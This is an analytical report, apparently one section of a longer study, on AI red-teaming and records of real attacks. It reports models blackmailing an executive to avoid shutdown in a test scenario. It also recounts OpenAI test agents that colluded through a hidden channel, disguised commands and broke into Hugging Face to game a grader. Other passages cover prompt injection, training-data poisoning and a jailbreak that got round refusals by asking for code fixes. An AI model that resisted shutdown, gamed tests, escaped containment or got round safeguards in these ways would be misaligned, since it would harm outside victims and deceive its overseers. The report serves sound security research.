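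The 1,700 hours are a total for many people, who probably spent much of that time on the same ideas, while the six hours are the time that one successful attack took. Their ratio of almost 300 therefore doesn't show how much stronger the first system is. The tests also set different thresholds for success. Anthropic's red-teamers had to get answers to all eight questions in a set, in about as much detail as an unprotected model would give. If every hour had the same chance of success, the average time to a jailbreak would be at least about 570 hours by the rule of three. In practice, the chance varies because experts learn as they go and some people are much better at this than others.

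The GPT-5.5 result is most useful when compared with the leaderboard. Timm and colleagues also ran their 1,500 attacks on GPT-5.5, in the week of 29 June 2026, and found no universal jailbreak. OpenAI may have strengthened the safeguards between the two tests, and the two teams may have defined "universal" differently. Still, a system that resists 1,500 prepared attacks may not withstand one expert who spends a working day adapting an attack to it. Developers can use prepared attacks to test whether casual attackers can break a model, but they need to hire an expert to find out whether a determined attacker can.

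### Prompt injection in current models

The figures from Nasr and colleagues cover defences published by 2025. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched a public Frontier Hazard Tracker for newer models in December 2026. One of its 17 tests measures how often an attacker can hijack a model with hidden instructions within 15 attacks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate at 2.3 per cent, with Anthropic's models close behind, and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest at 94.3 per cent. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7 per cent for another open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

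These success rates depend on the limit of 15 attacks. If every attack had the same chance of working, a rate of 94.3 per cent within 15 attacks would mean that each one succeeds about 17 per cent of the time, and a rate of 2.3 per cent would mean less than 0.2 per cent. An attacker with no limit would do better against every model on the list. Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse also weaken under sustained attack.

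Google's first place here is compatible with its poor result on FAR.AI's leaderboard, because the tracker tested a newer Gemini and this result covers prompt injection, while the leaderboard covers jailbreaks. The tracker is more relevant to a company choosing a model for an email assistant, and the leaderboard to one worried about users seeking weapons advice.

Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, warned that attackers increasingly use long passages resembling computer code, which models treat as genuine instructions. Gray Swan says it funds its own public tests and controls the findings, although it developed 12 of the tests with Nvidia. The partnership does not seem to have helped Nvidia's model on prompt injection, where it came last.

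### When a model identifies the test

An unconvincing scenario can lower the measured rate of misbehaviour because the model may recognise it as a test. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright et al., 2025), an Anthropic study, put models in charge of a fictional company's email, where they could read that an executive was about to shut them down and was having an affair. In one version, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the scenario was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This comparison can't prove that the stated belief caused the difference, because something else in a run could have affected both the belief and the blackmail. Later that year, Anthropic tested causation more directly by suppressing patterns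 of internal activity associated with recognising a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. The problem matters more when a red team wants to know what an assistant will do unprompted than in ordinary jailbreak tests, where a model should refuse to help with a weapon even if it recognises the test. A low rate of unprompted misconduct in an obviously artificial scenario may not carry over to real use.

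## Records of real attacks, including attacks once called theoretical

Records of attacks show what attackers have actually done to systems, rather than what a red team can do in tests, so they can be used to check the advice to fix exploited weaknesses first. Such records go back much further in software security than in AI.

### How many software flaws attackers use

Attackers use only a small share of the flaws that researchers publish. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports 495 flaws for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck, the security company where Garrity works, divides this count by the number of CVE identifiers published in the same six months, which gives 1.4 per cent. The ratio was 2.7 per cent in the second half of 2023 and has fallen because publication is growing faster than exploitation. Between the second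 half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10 per cent and the number of published flaws by 45 per cent.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026. The group saw attackers exploit an even smaller share of the flaws disclosed in 2026, 0.23 per cent or about one in 431, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Unlike VulnCheck's ratio, Google's figure excludes older flaws that attackers first used in 2026. It will probably rise as the flaws age, since monthly disclosures more than doubled from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August and attackers have had little time to use the newest ones.

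The number of flaws reported as exploited also varies by source. For the first half of 2026, VulnCheck lists 495, while Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* lists 239 and puts CISA's catalogue at 82. VulnCheck's decoy computers recorded attacks on 61 flaws from its list, and CISA had added only 12 of those to its catalogue. A flaw's absence from the government catalogue is therefore weak evidence that nobody is exploiting it.

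Even the highest of these counts supports ranking flaws by whether attackers exploit them. Suppose a firm's software has 1,000 published flaws, attackers use 14 of them, and the firm can repair 100. If it chooses at random, it will probably fix one or two of the 14. If it knows which flaws attackers use, it can fix all 14 and 86 others.

The existence of an exploit is a much poorer guide. Flashpoint found public or working exploit code for 19 per cent of the 21,667 flaws it collected in those six months, or about 4,100, compared with 239 under attack. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for flaws with 2025 identifiers and linked much of the growth in exploits to AI-generated proofs of concept, some of them useless or misleading.

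### How quickly attacks follow

Ranking by known exploitation works only if a firm hears about an attack on someone else in time to repair its own systems. Let *r* be the time between the first attack anywhere and its appearance in a public record, *f* the time the firm then takes to fix the flaw, and *a* the time between the first attack anywhere and the attack on this firm. The record protects the firm only if:

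*r* + *f* < *a*

Published figures on how quickly attackers exploit flaws measure different intervals. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, estimates in *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) that the mean time to exploit a flaw was −7 days in 2025, meaning that exploitation began on average a week before a patch was available. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. VulnCheck's median time from a flaw's publication to evidence of exploitation is much longer, but it also fell, from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. A mean can be negative while the median is positive if attackers used some flaws long before anyone else knew about them.

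Attackers began exploiting 23.4 per cent of the flaws on VulnCheck's 2026 list, or about 116, on or before the day they were published. Ranking published flaws could not have protected the first victims of those attacks. The share was higher in 2025, at 28.9 per cent, so an increase in attacks on unpublished flaws does not explain the shorter median.

Google's figures also show that attackers are exploiting more flaws that are already public. Newly exploited flaws rose from an average of 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in 2026, according to TechRadar's *It is possible that threat actors are finding it more accessible* (2026). Zero-days, which attackers exploit before a fix exists, rose only from 8 to 11 a month, so known flaws account for about 4.5 of the 7.5 extra flaws per month. Google suggests that AI may be a reason, because a model can compare a program before and after an update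 and work out what the update repaired. In November 2026, Google found an AI framework designed to turn patches into exploits, as Laurente-Ticong (2026) reports in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*.

A campaign against PaperCut, a print-management program, shows how short *a* can become. Ezra and Zhang (2026), in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, a newsletter article from the venture capital firm a16z, describe what the security company GreyNoise found. On 31 August 2026, one person used a few hundred AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks) to exploit two flaws that had been public for four days. The agents wrote exploits and broke into their first victim in under four hours. When the full campaign started the next morning, it compromised 11 organisations in 26 seconds. GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims in 48 countries, and half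 of the victims were schools.

A firm had four days to act if it started when the flaws became public, but less than a day if it waited for news of the first victim. Four days is enough to meet the three-day deadline that CISA now sets for the most urgent repairs, provided a fix was available. Speed would not have helped in another case that Ezra and Zhang describe, in which two flaws in PHP, a language that runs most websites, leaked before they were patched. Amazon's decoy servers recorded exploit attempts 12 hours before the fix came out.

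An attacker may not need a leak. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer who found that his AI agents could discover an exploit from a rough idea of the flaw. He could have used it well before the public patch. Open-source developers usually keep the details of a flaw secret while they prepare a fix, but this protects users less if a rumour is enough to find the flaw.

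These cases are not yet part of a general surge in early attacks. Garrity found that attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, about the same as in 2024 and 2025. In Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, exploiting flaws became the most common way into victims' systems and started 31 per cent of breaches. But Verizon's researchers blame slow patching more than AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026).

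Many organisations make little use of the evidence they already have about real attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* reports that the credit rating company found a median repair time of 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to exploit, only 20 days shorter than the 107 days for other flaws.

Attackers have so far exploited flaws found by AI no more often than other flaws. Garrity traced 1,061 flaws found by AI and found that attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3 per cent, almost the same as the overall rate. Anthropic claimed more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for finding software flaws with AI, but Garrity could link only 126 to published identifiers and one to an attack. He concludes that the danger has been overhyped relative to the evidence. However, the flaws are recent and, on average,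 more serious than others. Google found that half of those it attributed to AI let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26 per cent of the others. After an AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, one group of attackers exploited it within four days of disclosure and five more groups did so within a week.

Known exploitation is still a good reason to fix a flaw first, but the lack of it is now a weaker reason to delay fixing other flaws, especially those that attackers can reach over the internet and exploit automatically. CISA's 2026 criteria reflect this by allowing a flaw to qualify for the three-day deadline even if it isn't in the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities.

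### What threat reports say about AI

Reports from developers and security firms mostly describe people using AI to attack ordinary targets. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They sorted the activity using ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques kept by the US non-profit MITRE.

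Most of these users wanted help preparing an attack. Two thirds (560 accounts) developed malicious software, and 64.7 per cent disguised files or code to avoid detection. Only 6.5 per cent used the model to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Those 54 accounts had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so the percentages may not hold for all of Anthropic's banned users, let alone for attackers who use other models.

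Verizon reached a similar conclusion about preparation. Most AI-assisted malware used well-known techniques, with a median of 55 existing programs that did the same thing. Fewer than 2.5 per cent of cases involved a technique with one known example or none. This finding supports the practitioners who say attackers prefer familiar methods, but it is not fully independent of Guru and colleagues' study, because Anthropic supplied some of the results to Verizon.

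Familiar techniques can do serious damage when a model combines them. In a spying campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, a group it calls GTG-1002 compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. An AI agent carried out much of the work without waiting for instructions, while people set the direction and controlled the final theft of data. The group received the maximum risk score of 100. A list of its techniques would not have identified it as the most dangerous, because it used 30, and dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many. Guru and colleagues attribute its higher score to the software the attackers built around the model, which let the model link one stage of the attack to the next.

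Firms disagree about how much AI has changed breaches. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches became the direct result of AI, and that most successful intrusions still came from basic human and organisational failures. IBM describes one in four malicious breaches in its 2026 report as AI-enabled, a 56 per cent increase on the previous year. IBM's figures do not measure how much AI added to attackers' capabilities, and the two firms' statements are compatible if "AI-enabled" includes attacks that would have succeeded without AI.

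Evidence that criminals use jailbreaks is thinner. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and attack planning, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks too. The reports count against the objection that nobody dangerous would bother to jailbreak a model, but they don't show how much the models' answers helped. Gleave leads FAR.AI, and the article argues for better ways to report jailbreaks.

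Attacks on AI products often exploit the ordinary software around the model. Garrity lists 28 flaws in such products that attackers began to exploit in the first half of 2026. Attackers who broke into Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, stole login credentials and used the victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. Google counted 2,076 published flaws in AI-related software over 20 months but could confirm exploitation of only a handful. Both counts are consistent with what Microsoft's red team found with the outdated video tool.

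### How MITRE ATLAS separates use from demonstration

MITRE keeps a second catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems. It gives each technique one of three levels of maturity:

- **Feasible:** researchers have made the technique work in an academic or laboratory setting.
- **Demonstrated:** a red team or researcher has made it work on a realistic AI system.
- **Realized:** an attacker has used it in a real incident.

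ATLAS also labels each case study as an exercise or an incident, so a tester can check whether a technique has been recorded in a real attack or only in demonstrations.

One incident is enough to put a technique at the top level, "realized", just as one intrusion can put a software flaw in CISA's catalogue. The level therefore does not show how common a technique is. CISA lists flaws in specific products, so a firm can check whether it has installed the repair. But ATLAS lists general techniques, such as prompt injection, that may work on one email assistant and fail on another, so a firm still has to test its own product.

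A catalogue can also lack a category for something new. Guru and colleagues could classify all 13,873 actions in their data under ATT&CK, but they found that it had no entry for an AI agent that runs a whole attack and decides what to try next. That feature distinguished the most dangerous group in their data.

### From first demonstration to first known use

The interval between a demonstration and a real attack varies from days to many years, and some attacks never leave the laboratory.

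| Attack | First described or shown | Objection | First known use by attackers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forging a signature with two files that share an MD5 fingerprint | 2004, with a forged web certificate in 2008 | Others could not repeat the forgery without the unpublished method | Flame malware, with a certificate from February 2010 | About 5½ years, or 14 months from the forged web certificate |
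| Prompt injection through messages to a bot | September 2022 | The worst result was an embarrassing answer | September 2022, as a prank | Days |
| Prompt injection through web pages, emails and files | February 2023 | Few assistants could do anything harmful | By August 2024 | At most 18 months |
| Running code on Ray servers without a password | November 2023 | Users were responsible for keeping Ray off the open internet | September 2023 | None, because the attacks came first |
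| Using AI to write an exploit for an unknown flaw | Forecast in 2018 | Only security researchers had publicly used AI for attacks | Reported in May 2026 | About 8 years |
| Poisoning the public training data of a large language model | February 2023 | Attackers could not get enough material into the data | No confirmed case | – |
| Stickers that make a car misread a road sign | 2017 | A moving car sees the sign from many angles, and knocking it over is easier | No known case | – |
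| Voice commands too high-pitched for people to hear | 2017 | The attacker's loudspeaker must be within about two metres | No known case | – |

MD5 turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Software makers used to sign the fingerprint, so a signature on one file was also valid for any other file with the same fingerprint. In 2004, Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues published pairs of inputs with the same fingerprint, called collisions, but the inputs were meaningless blocks of data. In 2008, another team used a more flexible collision to forge a certificate that web browsers would trust. Microsoft said in a security advisory that this did not significantly increase the risk to its customers, because the team had not published the method and nobody could repeat the attack without it.

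Flame, a spying program that researchers discovered in 2012, used an MD5 collision to pass as a Windows update from Microsoft. Marc Stevens, who had worked on the 2008 forgery, found that Flame's makers had used their own variant of the method, so keeping the 2008 method secret had not stopped them. Microsoft was right that few attackers could repeat the forgery at the time, but one well-funded group was enough for a real attack.

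Prompt injection got its name in September 2022, after Riley Goodside, a data scientist, showed that text from a user could override a model's original instructions. Within days, people on Twitter were tricking a bot that promoted remote work into posting absurd statements. These attacks did little harm while models could only write text.

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described the more serious version, which uses hidden instructions, in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). When the security company Kaspersky searched for such instructions in 2024, it found job applicants trying to influence automated screening and website owners promoting their products, but no serious criminal use.

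EchoLeak showed that the same weakness could expose a company's secrets. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security revealed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's files and messages, send internal data to an outsider. The victim did not have to click anything. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, fixed it on its own servers and said no customers had been affected. EchoLeak is a proof of concept against a widely used product, with no known attack. The case closely resembles the email assistant with automatic replies described at the start. A team that had dismissed prompt injection as a prank would have had no reason to look for this flaw.

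Most later cases involved people seeking a modest advantage. In July 2025, the newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 research papers online with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise them. In March 2026, Palo Alto Networks reported finding hidden instructions on live web pages, including an attempt to get a scam advertisement past an AI reviewer. These attacks needed little skill, and each became worthwhile only after companies or reviewers had let a model make a decision.

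Ray is a program that spreads AI work across many computers. It lacked a password check, but its maker, Anyscale, disputed that this was a flaw because users were supposed to run Ray on a protected network. Many did not, and the security company Oligo reported in March 2024 that attackers had been breaking into exposed Ray servers for about seven months. A red team would have needed to check whether customers were actually running Ray on protected networks.

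AI-written exploits took much longer to appear in the record. Brundage and colleagues described the possibility in a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. In May 2026, Google said it had found the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). The exploit got around the second login check in a popular administration tool, and the criminals planned to use it on many victims at once. Their setup errors probably interfered with the attack, and Google told the tool's maker, which issued a patch. By the end of August, the PaperCut campaign had shown that agents could also write exploits for known flaws and use them on hundreds of victims.

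Training-data poisoning has come closer to practical use, but no attack on a large language model has been confirmed. Most earlier studies did not explain how an attacker would get material into the training data, but *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described a way to do it. Large image collections are often lists of web addresses, some of which expire. The researchers calculated that an attacker with $60 could buy enough expired addresses to control about 40,000 images, or 0.01 per cent of a collection of 400 million.

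A second objection was that an attacker needs a large share of the training data. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute weakened this objection by training language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after a chosen phrase, although the largest had seen more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The poisoned documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text, whereas the poisoning papers that Grosse and colleagues discuss all assumed at least 10 per cent.

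This result suggests the attack takes much less effort than previously thought, but the experiment tested only a fairly harmless effect. It did not show that 250 documents could make a leading model leak data or write unsafe code, or that the effect would survive later safety training. The attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters.

Poisoning is already a real threat to some simpler systems. Elie Bursztein of Google reported in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large attempts within a few months to corrupt Gmail's spam filter by marking spam as legitimate mail. The filter learned from users' reports, so spammers had regular access to its training data, and they had an obvious reason to use it.

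Attackers have no similar reason to put stickers on road signs. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues made a classifier misread a stop sign in about 85 per cent of video frames from a moving car. This partly answered the objection about viewing angles, but not Gilmer and colleagues' point that an attacker could knock the sign over instead. No sticker attack on a road sign is known after nine years, so Gilmer and colleagues' objection has held up much better than Microsoft's.

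The table can't show how often theoretical attacks become real, because attacks that someone later used are much easier to remember than the thousands that nobody used. The objections are more informative. Those that depended on secrecy, careful users or models without tools failed when those conditions changed. The objection to altered road signs is that there is an easier way to do the same harm, and it will hold as long as that remains true.

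### The Hugging Face intrusion

Before July 2026, an AI agent escaping from a test and attacking an outside company alongside hundreds of other agents was a speculative scenario. That month, agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is OpenAI's account of the attack. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation with 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure what they could do, and had tried to keep them off the internet. An internal research model did most of the damage.

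METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an internal service that OpenAI had never meant for messages. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined the attack. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out the investigation.

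The agents were trying to cheat on their tasks, not to harm Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They soon worked out how to produce the correct answers but believed that an automated grader would also check how they had found them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the grader. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions as a motive, though it also says most agents already had their answers. OpenAI's test did not include the check they expected, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

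This attack is hard to describe with a threat model built around an attacker's goals, money and access, because nobody had told the agents to attack the company. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra writes that before she joined METR's investigation, she had wrongly assumed that a few agents escaped separately to steal answers. She had not expected them to form large teams or risk failing their own tasks to help others.

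OpenAI had earlier warnings. On 12 May, during training, an agent left its first message for other agents, and by the end of the month an internal team had seen both the messages and forbidden internet access. In early July, agents overloaded the service and caused an outage. OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests, but the people who led the response did not know how significant the messages were. The agents rebuilt their message board the same day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. A record that counted only harm to outsiders would start on 9 July at the earliest, when an agent broke into an application on another company's cloud service.

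METR's evidence has gaps. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis of about 1,300 very long transcripts to AI agents that were often unreliable. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent had disguised at least one of its commands. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though METR says any omission important to its conclusions is noted in the text. OpenAI used some of METR's findings in its own account, so the two reports are not fully independent.

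The conditions were also far from normal use. Gabe Goodhart of IBM points out that researchers had given the models offensive goals and reduced their safeguards. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. Those safeguards would limit the risk from customers' use but not from the company's own tests, where the incident happened. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed tests in which models had reached outside systems, and METR has documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, escaping tests or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

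The intrusion is a recorded case of a scenario that had been conjecture. It also gives reason to think similar incidents are more likely, such as agents misusing a company's internal systems during ordinary work. Cotra goes further and considers the incident more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to an AI takeover. That is a forecast about how fast such behaviour will grow, and the record of one week in July isn't enough to confirm or refute it.

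### Attacks missing from the records

A record contains only attacks that somebody noticed, understood and reported. Let *d* be the chance that this happens after a successful attack, and assume that each attack is independent. The chance that *n* attacks leave no record is then:

(1 − *d*)^*n*

If *d* is 10 per cent, ten successful attacks leave an empty record 35 per cent of the time. With 50 attacks, the figure falls to about 0.5 per cent. An empty record is therefore good evidence against widespread use, but a few careful attacks could easily go unrecorded.

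The value of *d* varies greatly. Victims learn of ransomware when they receive a payment demand, while spies try to stay hidden. Kutscher describes spying software that remained in networks for nearly 400 days. Companies often keep activity logs for only 90 days, so by the time the victims discovered the software, they could no longer tell how the attackers had got in. Poisoned training data could be even harder to trace, because it might have no visible effect until someone used the attacker's chosen phrase.

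Records of attacks on AI products have further gaps. Cloud companies often repair flaws on their own servers without requesting a CVE identifier, so those flaws never enter the usual statistics. Anthropic can study its own users but not someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer. The agents in the PaperCut campaign used a cheap open-weight model, and GreyNoise learned about it from the attack rather than from the model's developer.

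An attack can also be missing from the records because nobody has wanted to carry it out, because those who wanted to lacked the skill, or because the right target did not exist yet. Lack of motive may protect road signs for decades. Email attacks on AI assistants became possible when companies gave the assistants access to their mailboxes. It is not safe to assume that nobody wants to use biological weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that some former Boko Haram members said they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons. If lack of skill is what stops such a group, a more capable model could remove that obstacle before any attack appeared in the records.

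## A disputed finding: the Fable 5 jailbreak of June 2026

In June 2026, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak. No attack had been confirmed, so officials, the developer and outside experts had to judge the danger from a red team's report, and they came to opposite conclusions.

### From release to recall

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. In April it had announced a similar model, Claude Mythos Preview, and limited it to selected organisations because it considered the model too good at finding software flaws for general release. Anthropic wrote in its launch post for Fable 5 that models of this class "present significant risks", so it offered the new model in two versions. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests.

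According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, its staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, notes, however, that the UK institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. CNAS takes this from Anthropic's documentation and does not say how many kinds of request the jailbreak worked on.

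Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found another way past the safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a White House call about something else. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* describes a more deliberate warning, in which Amazon called officials that evening to share its report. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

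On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down, and mentioned a "national security threat" without explaining it. The formal order arrived at 5:21 pm. It relied on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, and CNAS says no administration had used them against an AI model before. The order barred all foreign nationals from both versions, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

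Talks on 15 June ended without a deal, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026). On 26 June, the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. The next day, Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reported that some agencies had decided Fable 5 could safely return, but the Pentagon and the National Security Agency had not yet agreed. The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July with an additional safeguard.

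### What Amazon's researchers found

Amazon's report does not appear to be public. The fullest description comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounty. Anthropic sent her the report and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published on 14 June, she wrote that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read it.

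By her account, the researchers used open-source programs with known flaws and new programs in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when the researchers asked it to fix the code. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

On 12 June, Anthropic said it had seen a demonstration in which the model identified "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, added that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris mentions only scripts for testing repairs. Anthropic and Moussouris may be describing the same code, because a thorough test of a repair has to trigger the flaw in the old version of the program. Such a test is also a proof of concept that an attacker could use as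 a starting point.

### The safety margin and three classes of jailbreak

Anthropic considered the finding minor because of how it sets its classifiers. Defenders and attackers both begin by looking for flaws, so it is often unclear from a request which of them sent it. If the classifiers blocked only clearly harmful requests, some disguised ones would get through. Anthropic therefore also blocks many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this the safety margin. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate honest users.

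Anthropic then distinguishes three classes of jailbreak by what they unlock. The examples in this table are invented.

| Class | What the jailbreak unlocks | Anthropic's view | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Help that the classifier blocks only as a precaution | Very unlikely to be harmful | The model points out a well-known flaw in a program after first refusing to look. |
| Narrow harmful | One specific kind of harmful help | Usually low to moderate severity | The model writes one type of malicious program but refuses everything else. |
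| Universal | A wide range of harmful help | The most serious class | The same wording gets the model's help with every stage of an attack. |

On 30 June, Anthropic classified every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by then as minor. This is consistent with the flaw-finding described in Amazon's report. After the model's return, Anthropic published a list of permitted and forbidden uses, which classifies repairing simple or known flaws as benign and finding flaws that other tools can find as low-risk.

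The exploit code is harder to classify as minor. The same list includes exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 should refuse, and Anthropic says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Anthropic could answer that this exploit was too simple to matter, but then the finding is minor because other models can write the same code, and the classification depends on how well Anthropic made that comparison.

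### A threat or ordinary defensive work

Moussouris thought everything in the report was work that defenders do every day. They need a model to repair a file, explain the repair and write tests to confirm that it works, and she argued that removing this ability would make the model worse for defence. Anthropic also objected to the precedent. It wrote that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, developers could hardly release new models.

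Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the order. They argued that Fable 5 offered no unique advantage, because AI models had been finding flaws and writing working exploits at superhuman levels since the previous year. The signatories know other models well, so the letter is useful evidence about what those models can do, but it is much weaker evidence about Amazon's finding, since Moussouris says her colleagues had not read the report.

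Giving the administration's side, David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science and technology advisers, claimed that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). Sacks argued that a way to operate a cyberweapon is serious by definition. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

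The officials were worried about the safeguards separating Fable 5 from the abilities of Mythos 5. One told Axios that the administration did not see other companies' models as national security threats because none exceeded the level Mythos had set. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models could not fully answer that concern. *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, points out that Anthropic itself had judged the version without safeguards too risky to release. If users could easily get past the safeguards, the public version might be dangerous for the same reason.

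The order is poor evidence that the jailbreak was severe, because the government had other worries. Officials also suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, according to a source quoted in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. Gizmodo, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that officials had learned weeks earlier that about 50 organisations they hadn't known about already had access to Mythos. One was apparently a South Korean telecoms company that officials believed had ties to China. Anthropic and the government were also on bad terms for unrelated reasons, including a lawsuit between the company and the Pentagon. Senator Mark Warner questioned in CyberScoop whether the order rested on objective security concerns.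 Sacks denied that it was connected to the earlier disputes.

The lifting of the order also does not prove that the finding was harmless. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick based the decision on a new assessment of "diversion risks". DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic had first agreed to conditions that included proactively looking for security risks.

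### What the retest on weaker models can prove

Anthropic gave weaker models the tasks from Amazon's report and says that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

Anthropic ran this test itself while its newest product was off the market, so it had a strong interest in the result. In its post, Anthropic doesn't report how many attempts each model needed or whether the testers told the models where to look. A model that finds a flaw once in 50 attempts is less useful to an attacker than one that finds it every time. The result is still plausible because some of the flaws were already public and Moussouris expected other leading models to find them.

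Anthropic reports that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic does not say that they repeated the comparison with weaker models. CAISI does not appear to have published its own verdict. The Center for AI Safety mentions reports that officials had told CAISI earlier that month to stop publishing its model evaluations.

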